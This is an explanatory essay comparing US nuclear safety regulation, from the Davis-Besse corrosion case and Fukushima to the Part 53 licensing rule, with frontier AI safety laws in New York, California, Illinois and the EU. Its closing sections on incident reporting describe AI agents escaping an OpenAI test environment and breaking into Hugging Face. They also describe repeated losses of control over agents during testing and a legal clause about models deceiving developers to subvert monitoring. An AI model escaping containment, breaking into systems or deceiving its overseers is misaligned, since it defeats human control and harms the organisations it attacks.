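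Other signs pointed to a leak that was dissolving steel. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid 28 times from the containment's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters on the radiation monitors had usually lasted a month, but by May 1999 they clogged so often that workers were replacing them every other day. A laboratory found rust in the filters that November. The company installed air filters to catch the particles. NRC inspectors praised its efforts to find the source and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

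A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed an NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember the report, but said he would not have thought it significant at the time. According to the NRC task force, by the time of that shutdown the resident inspectors knew most, and perhaps all, of the facts needed to identify the leak, but had not put them together. Their regional managers were busy with plants that had worse reputations, and the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for part of the time.

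The NRC had also given up some of its ways of recognizing the pattern. In 1999 it abolished the office that analysed operating experience, to be more efficient. Its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid was optional, and inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The NRC cancelled that procedure on 17 September 2001, less than six weeks after issuing the bulletin on cracked nozzles.

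From the start of the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000 until the discovery, every rating Davis-Besse received was green. Inspectors had made numerous green findings there, but none about the leakage or the acid. The leak indicator turned white only at 0.5 gallons a minute, half the licence limit. The plant's leak rate in 1998–99 would have turned it white and brought a supplemental inspection, but the indicator did not yet exist. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had been leaking about 0.025 gallons a minute, a twentieth of the rate needed to turn the indicator white. A green indicator therefore gave almost no information about this danger.

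### What failed

A risk assessment is unreliable if it rests on false information, and FirstEnergy gave the NRC bad information. In its reply to GAO, the agency stressed that the law requires companies to provide complete and accurate information, and said that GAO had given this too little weight. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC in the autumn of 2001.

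The NRC task force thought that accurate answers to the bulletin might have led to the discovery only "a few months sooner". It attributed the larger failure to three causes: the agency and the industry had not followed up on experience at other plants, FirstEnergy had neglected safety problems, and the NRC had not used what it already knew when it assessed the plant. Managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

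The NRC was also reluctant to act on incomplete evidence. GAO found that officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, and they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. The NRC answered that its lawyers had not objected to the draft order and that it had not given a weak legal case as its reason for holding back. If so, it could have ordered the shutdown and chose not to. The agency's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision, which the NRC disputed. GAO found no records to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion, because the agency had not documented the meeting at which it made the decision and took a year to explain its reasons in writing.

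A harsher analysis by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group opposed to nuclear power, uses internal e-mails to argue that the NRC knowingly violated its own safety policies. GAO did not make that claim. It said there was too little documentation to judge whether the decision had been reasonable. Some staff were concerned about letting the plant keep running, but when managers asked, none said the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle.

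The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. This fairly answers the charge that the risk estimate caused the cavity, which was already years old. It is a weaker defence of the decision to let the plant keep running, because the staff did not know how long the head would hold. The plant ran for those last seven weeks because the estimate left out some accidents and the agency was unwilling to act without proof. The earlier years of corrosion are better explained by poor use of operating experience and a company that put production first. FirstEnergy probably thought putting production first saved money, but the two-year shutdown that followed cost it about $640 million.

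GAO also recommended that the NRC look for early signs that a company's approach to safety was deteriorating. The NRC refused to assess safety culture directly, arguing that such judgments were subjective and that involvement in a company's culture and organization would amount to managing the company. It preferred indirect evidence, such as how companies treated employees who raised concerns. The NRC's argument has some force, since attitudes are harder to measure than leaks. But in the same period the NRC required FirstEnergy to improve its safety culture before restarting Davis-Besse and to have it independently assessed every year for five years, so the agency was evidently willing to make such judgments after a plant had failed. In 2006 it added aspects of safety culture to the Reactor Oversight Process.

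### Did risk numbers become a new target?

Davis-Besse offers some evidence that they did. FirstEnergy and the NRC spent two months exchanging information about the CDF estimate, while the NRC's own figure kept changing. When the agency finally explained its decision, it relied partly on the fact that the result fell within the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The September finding that the plant failed four principles no longer appeared, and GAO found no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's measures had corrected the failures. The number is only one of five considerations under the guide, but it is easier to compare a number with a limit than to judge defense in depth.

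The officials involved did not all use the estimate that way. One distrusted the data and favoured the shutdown order. Others accepted the February date largely because of the estimate, and another said he had ignored it. The NRC wrote that some of its specialists gave more weight to the strength remaining in cracked nozzles at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the estimate had played an important part, but that nobody would ever know how large a part. No record suggests that anyone adjusted the estimate to fall below a threshold.

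The leak limit is a clearer case from the older system. It dates from 1973 and reflects what instruments could measure at the time. By 2000 both the company and its inspectors were treating a rate below the limit as a sign that the leak did not matter, much as Metropolitan Edison's examination scores had seemed to show that its operators were ready. Regulators then based the green threshold in the Reactor Oversight Process on the same limit, presenting a compliance standard as a measure of performance.

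Risk-informed inspection may have made the habit worse in one respect. It directs inspectors towards the equipment that the calculations rank as most important, and leaves lower-ranked matters with little scrutiny. Under the reporting rules introduced with it, inspectors also stopped writing about problems they considered minor, including Davis-Besse's leakage, although even a small leak can be serious if nobody knows where the water is going. Still, one plant is not enough to establish how common this was elsewhere, and inspectors working under the old rules had missed the same signs since 1998.

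### Fukushima and the "patchwork"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the plant's emergency generators and electrical equipment. Its defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres. Three reactors melted down over the following days. The same water could reach nearly all of the separate layers of protection, so they shared a weakness, like the two pumps in the beta-factor model.

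After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC asked a group of senior staff what it meant for American plants. Their report, published that July, found no imminent danger, but described the agency's approach to accidents beyond the design basis as a "patchwork" of requirements and voluntary measures. The NRC had added rules one at a time, on subjects such as a total loss of AC power, after an accident or a risk study revealed a gap. Other protections were industry promises. For example, inspectors could not enforce the guidelines for operators whose reactor has begun to melt.

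The group's first recommendation was to replace the patchwork with a coherent framework that balanced defense in depth with risk calculations. The framework would include a separate category of requirements for accidents beyond the design basis. This would have addressed a problem left over from the 1990s, when the NRC added risk-informed methods to the old rules without deciding how the two should fit together.

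The commissioners acted faster on equipment. In March 2012 they ordered every plant to obtain portable pumps and generators and to be able to keep its fuel cool through a long loss of power. The NRC treated the portable equipment as necessary for adequate protection, so the backfit rule's cost test did not apply. Plants also had to install better water-level instruments in their spent fuel pools, and reactors with containments like those at Fukushima needed reliable vents to release pressure. The NRC required all owners to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards.

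That test proved decisive for another proposal. In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filters for the vents, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas from a damaged reactor. Suppose such an accident happens twice in 100,000 reactor-years, a filter would spare the public 1 million person-rem, and the plant has 25 years left to run. With the $2,000 per person-rem that the NRC then used, the benefit is

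2/100,000 × 1,000,000 × 25 × $2,000 = $1 million

The accident figures are invented, but a filter was likely to cost many times that amount. The staff acknowledged that the calculated benefits did not cover the cost, but argued for the filters because they would add defense in depth and the estimates were uncertain. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but left the filters for further study, and in 2015 they dropped the idea. Their decision was consistent with the NRC's cost-benefit method, but it relied on an accident frequency that could be wrong by a large factor. The accident that prompted the decision had a cause that the plant's designers had underestimated.

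In 2013 the staff offered a reduced version of the broader framework, with a defined category for accidents beyond the design basis and clearer criteria for defense in depth. The commissioners postponed it and combined it with the risk management framework that a group led by Apostolakis, by then a commissioner, had proposed in 2012. In 2016 they accepted a staff recommendation to pursue neither. Supporters of that choice could argue that the urgent improvements were already under way, and that rewriting the rules for about 100 existing reactors would take a great deal of work and add little safety.

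In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a permanent rule on the portable equipment. They removed from the staff's draft a requirement that owners protect the equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes that were worse than the original design assumed. The majority held that the NRC could deal with the higher hazards plant by plant, and many owners had already prepared for them. The two dissenters thought the change dropped the main lesson of Fukushima. Under the final rule the equipment must survive the hazards in the plant's design basis, and protection against anything worse depends on individual NRC decisions and on what owners have agreed to do.

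## Licensing new reactors on risk and performance

In 2016 the commissioners decided against creating a new framework for existing reactors, but Congress ordered one for new reactors in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019. The act gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write a "technology-inclusive" framework, meaning one that works for any type of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Developers could choose whether to use the framework.

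Until then, applicants had two routes to a licence. Part 50 of the NRC's rules, which dates from 1956, has separate steps for construction and operation. Part 52, added in 1989, combines them. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) notes that only two reactors approved under the 1989 process have reached commercial operation. That is weak evidence against the rules, since high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged orders.

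The NRC wrote both sets of rules mainly for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as their coolant. NRC's *Part 53*, the agency's web page on the new framework, repeats what the agency acknowledged to Congress in 2012, that the "specific and prescriptive aspects" of its rules clearly focus on such plants. For example, the rules limit the temperature of fuel cladding to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, but some molten-salt reactors have no cladding because their fuel is part of the hot liquid that circulates through the core. "Core damage" has no obvious meaning in those reactors either, since their fuel is molten during normal operation.

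Developers of such designs had to ask for an exemption from each rule that did not fit. Because the rules were written for water-cooled reactors, they also left out some necessary protections, such as those against sodium fires in a reactor cooled by liquid sodium.

### An application under Part 53

The NRC published the new framework, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. Suppose a company wants to license a small reactor cooled by helium, with grains of uranium fuel inside ceramic coatings and blocks of graphite around them. (The company and its figures are invented.)

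The company starts with safety functions. eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) specifies only the main one, limiting the release of radioactive material. The company has to identify the others its design needs, such as removing heat or controlling chemical reactions. In this design, the coatings hold the radioactive material in, so the company must keep them from overheating. It must also keep air and water away from the hot graphite, because they would corrode it.

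The applicant then chooses the accidents to analyse. Under Part 50, much of that list was already set, starting with the large pipe break. A Part 53 applicant compiles its own list using a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation or both. The list must range from events that the company expects during the plant's life to very unlikely ones, and include combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards such as floods. The rule gives no frequencies for these categories. The Licensing Modernization Project, an industry method, sets the boundaries at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 5 in 10 million per plant-year. The NRC endorsed this method in 2020 and largely based Part 53 on it.

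At least one event must be a design-basis accident, which the company analyses in the traditional deterministic way. Nobody at the boundary of the area the company controls may receive more than 25 rem in any two hours after the release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

For the remaining events, the company proposes its own measure of the plant's total risk and a level that the measure must stay below. The rule calls these measures "comprehensive risk metrics". Core damage frequency would suit the helium reactor badly, so the company might use the yearly risk of fatal cancer to someone living nearby:

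risk = Σ (frequency of the event × chance that it gives a neighbour fatal cancer)

Suppose air enters the core once in 10,000 years and gives a neighbour a 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. A worse failure happens once in a million years and gives a 1 in 500 chance. The total is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 × 1/500 = 1.2 in 100 million

That is far below the 2 in a million in the 1986 health objectives. But Part 53 lets the company use a different measure or limit, as long as both are "acceptable" to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety".

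The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis from a research group that supports nuclear power, lists the lack of a clear definition of "safe enough" among the rule's shortcomings. Pigford made nearly the same complaint about the NRC in 1979. The vagueness lets the NRC treat different designs sensibly, but it also means reviewers must decide what is safe enough one application at a time.

The risk evaluation also helps sort the plant's equipment into three classes: safety-related equipment, other equipment that matters to the plant's risk or to defense in depth, and everything else, which can be of ordinary commercial quality. Section 50.69 offers a similar scheme as an option, but anyone who uses Part 53 must apply it to the whole plant and cannot classify only the systems where they expect savings. The company must also update its risk evaluation at least every five years.

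Emergency planning can depend on the same calculations. A Part 53 applicant may follow the standard requirements, which set a 10-mile zone, or the alternative in Federal Register's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023). The alternative scales the zone to the plant, so a small reactor's zone may end at the site fence. The zone covers the area where people might receive more than 1 rem over four days and would need prompt, pre-planned protection. The calculation takes into account how likely the accidents are. The alternative also judges the owner partly by how well its staff respond in drills.

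### What stays prescriptive

Part 53 keeps many fixed requirements. Safety-related equipment must meet Part 50's quality assurance rules, and its designers must follow NRC-accepted engineering codes where these apply. Every plant must be able to stop the chain reaction and cool its fuel for a long time afterwards. It must also use noncombustible materials wherever practical and have instruments to record earthquakes.

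Much of the rest of Part 53 is management-based, in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Owners must "develop, implement, and maintain" programmes for radiation protection, ageing equipment, inspections and much else. The NRC nevertheless describes Part 53 as performance-based. That description fits the rules on radiation doses during normal operation, which inspectors can measure. It fits the rules on accidents less well, because nobody can observe how an unbuilt reactor performs in an accident, so reviewers will have to judge a prediction of its performance.

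Part 53 differs most clearly from Part 50 in dropping the single-failure criterion. The NRC's reason is that the criterion does not account for how likely a failure is or how much it matters. Applicants must instead use the risk evaluation to show that equipment is reliable enough, and must provide defense in depth. For events other than design-basis accidents, their analysis may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust".

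An emergency cooling system might depend on a single valve opening. Under the criterion, the company would have to add a second valve. Under Part 53, it could keep one if the valve were reliable enough and the plant had some other protection, such as a core that loses heat slowly through the vessel wall. The old criterion would have favoured the pair of ordinary pumps in the earlier beta-factor example, which failed about 11 times in 10,000 demands, over a safer single valve that failed once in 10,000.

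But the company has to know that the valve is that reliable. If a component never fails in n tests, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure probability is below about 3/n. Showing a probability below 1 in 10,000 this way takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. After 300 perfect tests, the true figure could still be 1 in 100, which would make the single valve about nine times worse than the two pumps. The company could add evidence from similar valves in other industries, but reviewers would then have to decide how similar they were. The single-failure criterion is crude, but it gives some protection when nobody knows how reliable a component is, which is common with new designs.

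### How the drafts changed

NRC staff began discussing draft language in public in 2020. By 2022 they were working on two versions, one built around PRA and one closer to traditional analysis. The commissioners dropped the more traditional version before the formal proposal of October 2024. The proposal drew 152 submissions containing 915 comments, according to the agency's published response (NRC, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that some parties had considered earlier versions unusable.

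Early drafts of the rule included the numerical health objectives as limits. The commissioners replaced them with metrics that applicants propose. The final rule also relaxes the requirement for a PRA by permitting other methods. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had asked for a broader "risk evaluation", pointing out that the 2024 ADVANCE Act told the NRC to allow alternatives to PRA and that the commissioners had already said other methods could suffice. The change lets the designer of a very simple reactor avoid an elaborate study, but it will make applications harder to compare.

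At least one change made the rule stricter. The NRC had proposed letting some plants rely on colleagues to notice when a worker seemed impaired, instead of testing for drugs and alcohol. Commenters argued that observation works poorly where few people are on site. The agency agreed and added the tests.

The final rule also leaves out a requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), under which companies must reduce doses below the legal limits when they can do so at reasonable cost. If a plant's workers receive 1 rem a year and the limit is 5, the owner must still consider whether cheap shielding would lower the dose. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that the NRC answered objections by saying that a reference to Part 20, its general radiation protection rules, was sufficient.

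Part 20 contained the ALARA principle, so the deletion changed little at first. In July 2026, however, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from Part 20 and its other rules. *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*, published by ASNT, a society for nondestructive testing specialists, reports that the dose limits would stay the same. The comment period closed on 31 August. Critics of ALARA think it makes companies spend money reducing doses too small to matter. But it is also one of the few NRC requirements under which meeting the limit is not enough, and the Kemeny Commission wanted the industry to think about safety in general that way.

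### The wider revision

Part 53 grew out of the 2019 Act, but the NRC finished it during a much larger rewrite of its rules. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* gives the timetable as nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them. The 18 months ended on 23 November 2026.

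The NRC published its main licensing proposal in July 2026, more than four months late, and its December target for the final version is also past the deadline. Besides the alternative acceptance criteria described earlier, the proposal would let a company start building as soon as the NRC accepts its application for review, subject to conditions on safety, security and the environment. Applicants could depart from the general design criteria, a list of basic requirements in Part 50, without seeking an exemption. Companies with an approved programme for checking their computer models could change some methods of safety analysis without NRC review, and the agency would in some cases stop overseeing their suppliers. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year.

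The proposal would also set "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for sorting accidents by frequency, so that companies concentrate on credible accidents and avoid endless argument over far-fetched ones. But a threshold is only as reliable as the frequency estimates compared with it, as Fukushima had shown.

On 22 October the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies applying for commercial licences use analyses and test results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) has tested. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* says applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication. The NRC had expected to publish it within a week, but the guidance it issued on 23 November still described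 the rule as "being published separately", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

Opponents of the data rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections that some of the data might be classified, and that the Departments of Energy and Defense accept different levels of risk and different containment arrangements. The NRC added language confirming that its safety standards still apply. Reusing good test data is sensible, and a demonstration can show whether the coolant and instruments behave as the designers predicted. But three trouble-free years provide almost no direct evidence about an accident expected once in 10,000 years.

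The hearings rule appeared in the Federal Register on 3 November and applies to contested proceedings announced on or after 3 December. It sets time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the application's complexity. Hearings will begin soon after the NRC accepts that an opponent has raised a valid issue, instead of waiting for the staff's technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes NRC General Counsel Matt Pociask saying that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent".

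National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the agency dropped two proposals after receiving comments. One would have restricted representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have made opponents argue the merits of an issue before the agency had admitted it. The agency did not change its standard for admitting issues. Starting hearings early could still put opponents at a disadvantage, because they may have to present evidence before they can read the staff's finished evaluation of the same issue.

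The most recent of these rules concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who answered Lochbaum's criticisms of PRA. The NRC published the rule on 17 November as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on issues that are "novel or noteworthy". It will no longer review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it will lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The law allows up to 15 members. The committee had nine over the past year, and the NRC has set a minimum of seven.

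### Who checks the calculations

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in March that the old rules date from a time when engineers knew less about reactors and had poorer tools for analysing them, and that Part 53 was "removing the friction in legacy frameworks". Jeremy Bowen, a senior NRC official, expected reviews to take 18 months or less and applications to cost half as much or less. In 2023 the agency's staff had estimated that a single applicant would save $54 million to $68 million. Bowen said several developers had expressed interest in using the rule.

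Congress had pressed for speed as well. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, said in the Senate EPW Committee's *Chairman Capito Leads First EPW Oversight Hearing of NRC Since 2023* that for decades the agency "took too long, cost too much". She also praised its new mission statement for recognizing that nuclear energy benefits the public. A regulator can reasonably weigh those benefits, since delay has drawbacks too, but doing so brings the NRC somewhat closer to the old Atomic Energy Commission's double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power.

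Critics worry mainly that the NRC is relaxing so many rules at once while losing staff. A reviewer can check a drawing for a second valve, but needs experience to judge whether a company's reliability estimate for a single new valve is believable. FedScoop reports above-normal attrition at the agency and a White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 that would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said, "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". He expected interns and fellows to replace them, and warned that the remaining staff would eventually be asked to do more than they could. Senators raised the possibility that steps would be skipped.

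This evidence is limited because Crowell was giving one commissioner's judgement, the cut was still a proposal, and a total head count does not measure how many people who can assess an unfamiliar reactor have left. His description is worrying mainly because of who is leaving. Thin staffing had helped the corrosion at Davis-Besse go unrecognized even though the reactor was a familiar type.

The agency's independence is also in doubt. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, without stating a cause. A February 2025 executive order requires independent agencies, including the NRC, to send significant rules to the White House for review before issuing them.

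The NRC has answered that its standards and its duty to review each application independently have not changed, and that nothing in the October rule lets it "forego an independent review". It also argues that good existing data will speed up reviews, and Part 53 should spare staff many exemption requests. If so, a smaller staff could do the same work. But the critics are asking whether the agency can do what its duties require, and the first part of its answer only restates those duties. The NRC had blurred a similar distinction in the dispute over Susquehanna's spent fuel pool.

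Outside review matters more under Part 53 than under Part 50 because so many decisions can depend on the same analysis. The helium reactor's risk evaluation would influence which accidents the company studies, which equipment gets special treatment and how large the emergency zone is. It could also support a smaller crew, and a site in a town of more than 25,000 people if the NRC accepted that the benefits to society justified the risk. If the analysts have underestimated how easily air can reach the graphite, that one error may make all of these protections too weak at once, a common-cause failure like the one in the two-pump example.

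The rule's requirement for defense in depth is supposed to compensate for such mistakes, but the company uses the same risk evaluation to judge whether its defense in depth is adequate. A second group of experts, the advisory committee, might catch the error. The committee held more than a dozen public meetings on Part 53, and NRC staff changed the drafts partly in response to its comments. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new limits on its work, saying they reflect its mission to advise on the safety of advanced designs. A first-of-a-kind reactor would presumably count as "novel", so the committee should still see the applications where its advice is most useful. It is more likely to miss problems that build up slowly in research, renewals and amendments, unless the commissioners ask it to review them.

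## What current AI safety laws require of developers

Part 53 requires reactor owners to "develop, implement, and maintain" many of their own safety programmes. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar requirement for AI developers. Its amended text, in New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. California and Illinois have similar laws, and the European Union has a broader one. The central requirement of these laws is management-based. They also include prescriptive rules about documents and deadlines, but none sets a measurable limit on risk.

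### Which companies the laws cover

To train an AI model, a developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Legislators chose which models to cover mainly by counting the arithmetic operations this takes. A "frontier model" under the RAISE Act is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later adjustments. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that total. (The chip figures are invented.)

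California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, uses the same number. Both states reserve the framework duty for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by computing power, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a short report with each release and report serious incidents.

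The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold.

Regulators can count computing operations and revenue before anyone knows what a model can do, but neither number measures how dangerous the model is. A new company with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt from the framework requirement in both New York and California.

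### What a framework must contain

The RAISE Act lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover. The company must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

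California's *SB 53* is worded slightly more loosely than New York's law. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" such topics, while New York requires a detailed account of how it "handles" them. Both laws let the company decide how to address these topics.

The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

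This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not what likelihood of harm is acceptable. The NRC's 1986 health objectives, by contrast, set numerical limits on yearly risk. A developer reading the RAISE Act cannot tell whether the acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Suppose Company A promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then releases a model without that test. Company B's framework has its own staff do the testing and lets a senior manager approve a release after reading their report. The manager reads the report and approves the release. No outsider tested either model, but only Company A has clearly broken the law, because the RAISE Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Company A could have avoided the violation by changing its framework before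 the release and publishing the change, with a justification, within 30 days.

New York's attorney general can act against some weak frameworks by suing a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that leaves out a required topic presumably would not comply. The state office that administers the act can also make rules to implement it and ask for more information. However, the act does not specify how cautious a company's thresholds must be. Its introductory findings mention "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the sections that impose duties do not.

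New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the law in 2025, which prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a general duty, in Coglianese's terms, and it would have let a court decide whether a company's precautions were good enough. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that omits the prohibition.

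### The European duties

The AI Act gives regulators more room to judge a company's precautions. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. Much depends on what the regulator considers adequate, as with the NRC's duty to ensure adequate protection. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026.

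A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must consider at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable tiers of risk and explains which are acceptable, allowing a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, except in cases such as when a model is demonstrably as safe as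 one that has already been through the process.

The risk tiers come closer to a performance-based rule than anything else in these laws, but the company sets the target. A Part 53 applicant also proposes its own risk measure and limit, but it cannot get a licence until the NRC accepts both. The AI Office does not license models, but it can request documents and run its own tests on a model, and the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. European regulators can therefore find a framework inadequate even if the company followed it, though they may do so only after the model's release.

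| Duty | Kind of rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a framework | Management-based | California, New York, Illinois, and the EU for companies that sign the Code |
| Publish specified information with each new model | Prescriptive | California, New York, Illinois |
| Report serious incidents | Prescriptive where the law fixes a deadline | All four |
| Carry out adversarial tests | Prescriptive about the activity, but the developer designs the tests | EU |
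| Mitigate systemic risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity | Close to a general duty | EU |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Prescriptive | Illinois |
| Keep risk below a level set by the government | Performance-based | None |

### Documents and incident reports

The prescriptive duties are mostly easy to check. When a New York developer releases a model, it must publish a report with details including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and of any involvement by outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries through freedom-of-information requests.

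Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details. This requirement differs from a licence because the state office does not have to assess the model before accepting the statement.

All three states and the Code set deadlines for reporting incidents:

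| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |

The states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

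The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of New York's definition requires death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and the reports of the attack mention none of these. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes such behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report an attack like this one, although the clause could cover agents that deliberately hid what they were doing.

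The same gap could affect many smaller incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. A regulator looking for patterns in such events, as the NRC began doing after Three Mile Island, could not rely on New York's mandatory reports.

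### Outside auditors

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the framework and audit duties start a year later. Companies that California and New York already require to publish frameworks will probably have had one for some time before their first Illinois audit.

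Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to verification. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. The audits should make it harder for a company to claim that it follows its framework when it doesn't. But Latham & Watkins describe them as compliance audits. Such an audit would catch Company A, which skipped a test it had promised, but could pass Company B, which had promised very little.

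On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent verification organizations to assess AI models. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, so developers do not have to hire one of these organizations. According to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a state agency must certify the organizations by 1 January 2028. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

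Auditors may find it difficult to be independent of developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. A small auditor may be unable to afford an investigation without the developer's help, though METR's reliance on OpenAI does not show that its findings were biased.

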